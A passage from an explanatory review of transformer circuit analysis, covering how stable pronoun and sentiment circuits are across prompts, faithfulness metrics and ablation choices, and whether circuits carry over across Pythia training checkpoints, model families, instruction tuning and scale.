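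The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of distinct mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. Llama's pronoun circuits for stereotyped and factual gender have a similar asymmetry, since the stereotype circuit does better on factual cues than the factual circuit does on stereotyped ones. Edge overlap would not have distinguished one-way from two-way transfer. Median overlap was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for two-way pairs, compared with 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions.

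### Grouping the prompts first

If different prompts use different mechanisms, averaging their scores hides this. Rai and colleagues therefore propose sorting the prompts before the search:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt with PCA, and sort the prompts into clusters with K-means.
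4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

For GPT-2 small, this method sorted a mixture of prompts from the two-name and repeated-sequence tasks into seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. Each cluster's circuit worked mainly on that cluster's task. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

The method was less reliable within a single task. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, 87–100% of the prompts fell in clusters dominated by one variant. Four of these pairs also divided clearly by which circuits worked on which prompts, compared with two when the prompts were split at random. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which someone studying an unfamiliar dataset would not know.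 They treat the clusters as hypotheses, which a researcher can test by running each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' prompts.

### Averaging over paraphrases on a pronoun task

None of these stability experiments uses a sentiment or gender task. *Beyond Patching* does include gendered pronouns among its 12 tasks, with prompts like "After the long meeting, Ronald said that" followed by "he". Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, averages over paraphrases such as "Following the long meeting, Ronald said that", which is meant to make a circuit less dependent on the wording.

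The method needs no corrupted prompts to find a circuit. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights for 100 examples of a task, averaging over five paraphrases of each. Within each layer, it treats the attention heads as one block and the MLP weights as another. It then uses singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients in each block. The score of a component u is

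score(u) = consistency of its block × share(u)

Consistency is high when the gradients from different examples point the same way. A component's share measures how much it contributes to the main directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

To evaluate a ranking of heads, the experimenters replaced the activations of the top heads with activations from a corrupted prompt, which had a name such as Amy. With a better ranking, replacing fewer heads is enough to remove the preference for the right pronoun. In GPT-2 small, reducing this preference to 20% of its original size took about 20 to 40 of the 144 heads with Spectral Circuit Analysis and about 5 to 15 with EAP-IG. Spectral Circuit Analysis also did worse than EAP-IG on this task in Pythia-160M. On the related task with stereotyped professions, it did better than EAP-IG in GPT-2 when both were limited to ten heads or fewer.

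The paper also concludes that GPT-2 small has no circuit dedicated to pronouns, and instead reuses components from other tasks. Restoring the directions of two components that specialise in verb agreement raised the logit difference for pronouns by 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.80 on three verb-agreement tasks. This fits Kisako and colleagues' finding that verb-agreement circuits come closest to doing the pronoun task. But the appendix describes the set as four heads instead of two components. The result also did not recur in Pythia-160M, where a broader set of agreement components lowered the pronoun score by 0.72, which was not a significant change.

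It is not yet known whether the method gives more stable pronoun circuits. The paper varied the number of paraphrases only on the two-name task, where the match with the known heads changed little between 2 and 15 paraphrases. Averaging also assumes that the model uses the same mechanism for all the paraphrases. If it doesn't, the circuit could be a mixture of several mechanisms even if repeated searches keep finding it.

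### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The same circuit can get different scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit for the two-name task. The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%, meaning that its logit difference was 87% of the full model's.

The original test replaced the outputs of excluded heads with average values and treated each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, the typical score rose to well over 100%. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating the excluded parts at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, and the order of the names also affected the score.

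The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The original researchers averaged first, and reversing the order raised their circuit's score substantially.

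Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. Wu and colleagues later showed that the most extreme scores usually come from dividing by a very small number, as in Wu and Barez's multiple-choice questions. The unscaled errors on such prompts were smaller than on others, so the outliers are weaker evidence against a circuit than they seem.

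The choice of ablation has a more fundamental effect, because it partly defines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer built to report what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the model carries only information about position. Zeroing the edge destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. But replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt of the same length preserves the information, and the circuit can then leave the edge out.

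ACDC had appeared to fail on such models when it used corrupted values because its developers compared its results with the circuit that is correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. A pronoun circuit tested with zeros would similarly have to include whatever makes the model predict a pronoun at all.

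### Checks for a sentiment or gender circuit

A researcher who proposes a circuit for one of these tasks can test it in several ways:

1. **Repeat the search on resampled prompts.** Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The circuit's size and the edges that recur most often should accompany this number, since a few changed edges can dominate the index in a small circuit.
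2. **Test it on templates that played no part in the search.** A pronoun circuit from "The heroine went home because" should also work on "The heroine is nice, isn't", and the reverse. A sentiment circuit needs the same test with reworded instructions, which can change a model's classification of the same review. Tigges and colleagues tested their sentiment direction on real reviews, but they traced the nine heads on a single film template.
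3. **Search separately within groups of prompts.** For pronouns, the obvious groups are names, nouns like "sister" and stereotyped professions, each divided into masculine and feminine. If a model uses "he" by default, the masculine prompts may need much less of the circuit. For sentiment, plain praise and negated criticism ("not bad") should be separate. Each group's circuit should then face the other groups' prompts.
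4. **Change the search method and the corruption.** Parts that both EAP-IG and RelP select, with more than one kind of replacement for the key word, are less likely to be artefacts of one method.
5. **Report faithfulness under more than one ablation.** The report should give the spread across prompts and the raw logit differences, so that readers can tell a real failure from division by a small number.

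## Whether circuits carry over between models

A circuit that passes all of these checks still describes only one model. Most circuit research studies small open models at the end of training, so its value depends on how far the findings apply to other models, or to the same model after more training.

### What "the same circuit" means

Head 9.7 in GPT-2 small and head 9.7 in another model may have nothing in common except their position. All the heads in a layer have the same design and start with random weights, so chance partly determines which head ends up performing a given function. Matching heads by number makes sense only for versions of the same model, such as two checkpoints (copies saved during training) or a base model and its fine-tuned version.

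For models trained separately, "the same circuit" can mean several things:

- **The same algorithm:** Both models go through the same steps, such as collecting a name's gender at "is" and reading it from there, whichever heads do the work.
- **The same kinds of component at a similar depth:** Researchers compare depth by dividing the layer number by the total number of layers. Layer 8 of 12 and layer 21 of 32 are both about two thirds of the way through.
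- **A direction with the same effect:** Each model has a direction that switches "he" to "she". Nobody can simply copy the direction from one model to the other, because their vectors may differ in length and each model arranges its activations in its own way.

Two models can match in one of these ways and differ in another. For example, copy suppression heads make a word less likely if it has already appeared and the model is about to predict it. In the task with two names, these heads hurt GPT-2 small's circuit by lowering the right name's score, but help the Pythia models' circuit by lowering the wrong name's score.

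### Following Pythia through training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits in Pythia models of different sizes and at different stages of training. Each model has 154 checkpoints from a training run of 300 billion tokens. The researchers measured behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion.

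The researchers used four tasks: the task with two names, Greater-Than, verb agreement and gendered pronouns. The pronoun task had 70 prompts like "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't". The corrupted prompts replaced the name with one of the opposite gender, such as Mary. The hackathon judge had recommended this control for the GPT-2 circuit. At every checkpoint, the researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80%.

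On each task, all but the smallest model reached about the same performance by the end of training. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. Every model above 70 million parameters learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and on the two-name task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

To explain this shared timing, Tigges and colleagues measured when four kinds of attention head appeared in the circuits for names and years.

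| Kind of head | What it does | Task | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes the token that followed it | Two names, Greater-Than | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | Greater-Than | At about the same time |
| Name mover | Copies the right name to the answer | Two names | 2–8 billion tokens |
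| Copy suppression | Makes repeated words less likely | Two names | Over a similar period, at varying speeds |

At every model size, the heads appeared just before the model became good at the tasks, or at the same time. They also contributed most to the answers, so their appearance probably explains the improvement. The timing is approximate because the relevant early checkpoints are 1 or 2 billion tokens apart.

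The shared timing may also come from the shared training data. Tigges and colleagues relate the timing to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful in the data. All Pythia models train on the same text, so each skill would be useful equally often for every model. Models trained on different text might develop the same heads at other times.

A better test would vary one part of the training at a time. A 2026 conference abstract, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, describes versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their data or the subset of data they see. Their outputs differed but became more similar as training went on. Similar outputs don't prove that the circuits are similar, and the abstract leaves open whether mechanisms are universal.

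### Heads change jobs

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, stopped performing that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was taking it on. Performance on the tasks stayed steady, so other heads must have compensated. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss of one, may be part of the reason.

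They then tested whether the algorithm survived these changes. In the two-name task, it has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that one name has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name movers copy the remaining name, while copy suppression heads make the repeated one less likely.

For each step, they used path patching to calculate

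share explained = effect of the expected kinds of head / effect of all heads acting at that step

If the expected heads have a combined effect of 3.5 and all heads together have an effect of 5, the share is 70%. The effects are absolute values, so helpful and harmful heads don't cancel out.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share stayed above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. It didn't change sharply when heads swapped roles. The circuits had much the same structure at every size, although Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads.

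This is good evidence that a model can keep an algorithm while changing the heads that carry it out. But with a share of 50%, heads that don't fit the description account for the other half of the effect, and their part in the computation could change without affecting the score. The test also covers only the two-name task, and Tigges and colleagues warn that more complex tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

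### The pronoun circuit in Pythia

There is less evidence about pronouns. Tigges and colleagues report that the circuits for pronouns and verb agreement consist mainly of MLP blocks, with little activity in attention heads. This broadly fits the GPT-2 pronoun circuit, which also relies heavily on MLP blocks. Tigges and colleagues did not test whether Pythia collects a name's gender at "is", as GPT-2 small does, or whether the circuit's steps stay the same during training.

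Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, as measured by how much their components overlapped with those at earlier checkpoints. But the pronoun circuit sometimes changed substantially even late in training. Some of this change may come from the method used to find the circuit, since a small shift in a component's score can move it across the cut-off for inclusion.

Circuits were more stable in larger models in this comparison, whereas Méloux and colleagues found them less stable. Méloux and colleagues compared edges found with different data samples, while this comparison used whole components and different stages of training. The two findings may be compatible, because sets of components can stay similar while the connections between them change.

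Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both names and verb agreement, and 0.9 for Greater-Than. Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models have more heads doing the same job, rather than more specialised heads. The pronoun correlation is the weakest and rests on only a few model sizes. Larger models also have more components overall, so a larger circuit may still be a smaller share of the model.

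### Gender circuits in different model families

Pythia models share a design and training data, so comparing them can't show whether a circuit carries over to another family. Veloso and Schütze compared models from two families, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. The table shows the average probability of the expected pronoun after each kind of cue.

| Cue | Llama: "she" | Llama: "he" | OLMo: "she" | OLMo: "he" |
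|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender word, such as "woman" or "man" | 57% | 52% | 40% | 45% |
| Name | 79% | 77% | 80% | 74% |
| Noun with lexical gender | 55% | 66% | 58% | 68% |
| Stereotyped word | 15% | 55% | 9% | 36% |

Both models are most confident after names, and both give "he" after male-stereotyped words about four times the probability they give "she" after female-stereotyped words.

The gender circuits in Llama and OLMo look different, though. Veloso and Schütze took the edges common to all eight of their gender tasks and counted the kinds of components they connected. In the middle layers, Llama's edges mostly involved attention heads, while OLMo's mostly ran from one MLP block to another. The two models may therefore use different algorithms for gender. But the count treats every edge equally, so the models could still share the computation done by the few edges that matter most.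 Tracing where each model moves information about the gender of "Mary" would be a better test.

Hanna and colleagues studied pronouns in five models, one each from the Llama 3, Qwen 2, Mistral, OLMo and Gemma 2 families. Pronouns are a good task for comparing circuits between models because all five models choose them almost perfectly. On the two-name task, accuracy ranges from 55% to 79%, so differences between circuits could reflect differences in ability. However, the published overlap and cross-task scores are averages over the five models, so they don't show whether the pronoun circuits differ between models.

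Results for individual models suggest that averages across models can be misleading. In Kisako and colleagues' tests, the pronoun circuit's performance on verb agreement differed between Llama and Qwen3 models of the same size, and between Qwen3 models of different sizes. So neither family nor size alone predicts how much circuitry the two tasks share. The effects of ablating the units for grammatical agreement also varied greatly between models.

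### Sentiment circuits in different model families

The 2023 sentiment study covered two model families but examined its main circuits on different tasks, using film reviews for GPT-2 small and stories about two people for Pythia-2.8B. Both models stored sentiment at neutral words or punctuation, which suggests a shared strategy, but the study can't show whether they would use the same steps for the same task.

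Nguyen and colleagues gave models from three families the same task, completing a sentence with the opposite sentiment. The models had similar attention heads for preserving the original word, but seemed to differ in how much their heads contributed to changing the sentiment. The GPT-2 circuit is therefore only a partial guide to the others.

Storage at punctuation may not carry over either, since Chauhan and colleagues found little sign of it in a Gemma model. They used a logic task rather than a sentiment task, so Gemma might still store sentiment at punctuation.

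### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions before releasing it as a chatbot. Hanna and colleagues studied only base models but expect instruction-tuned ones to give similar results. They cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base and instruction-tuned models have similar learned features, and Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. Prakash and colleagues used a task about which object is in which box, so applying their finding to pronouns or sentiment is a guess.

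There is some similar evidence for gender. In Llama 2, the head that attends to feminine cues when the model translates the name of a profession gave those cues more attention after training for translation, and slightly more again after instruction tuning. This suggests that the head kept its role, though the only evidence is attention weights.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use irrelevant information, as Eshuijs and colleagues showed with actors' names in film reviews. Ordinary instruction tuning has a different purpose, but some forms of fine-tuning may alter a sentiment circuit.

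Researchers can test whether a circuit survives fine-tuning more directly than whether it carries over between model families, because the heads of a base model correspond to those of its tuned version. They can run the base model's pronoun circuit in the tuned model and measure its faithfulness there. If faithfulness is high, the circuit still works, and a new search in the tuned model would show whether tuning has added others.

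### The limit of model size

Hanna and colleagues chose models of 2 to 8 billion parameters because, in 2025, these were the largest their search methods could handle with the available memory and computing power. One reason for this limit is the number of edges. Veloso and Schütze note that 100,000 edges make up less than 7% of the graph in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they studied, so the full graph has more than 1.4 million edges, over 40 times as many as in GPT-2 small.

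EAP-IG avoids a separate run for each edge, but each run still takes more compute in a larger model. Covering four tasks at all 154 checkpoints takes 616 searches for each Pythia model, and Tigges and colleagues left out the two largest models because of the compute required.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. In 2025, Anthropic applied attribution graphs to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, on tasks that included rhyming poems and addition. An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. Another prompt may produce a different graph, so these graphs aren't directly comparable with a pronoun circuit averaged over many prompts.

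The limit matters most for abilities that small models lack. Hanna and Ameisen's largest model, for example, was the only one that showed clear evidence of planning a noun before choosing "an". Even small models choose English pronouns correctly, so a small model is a reasonable place to start looking for a pronoun circuit, but a larger model may also reach the same answer in other ways. Veloso and Schütze call for studies of gender circuits in larger models and other designs.
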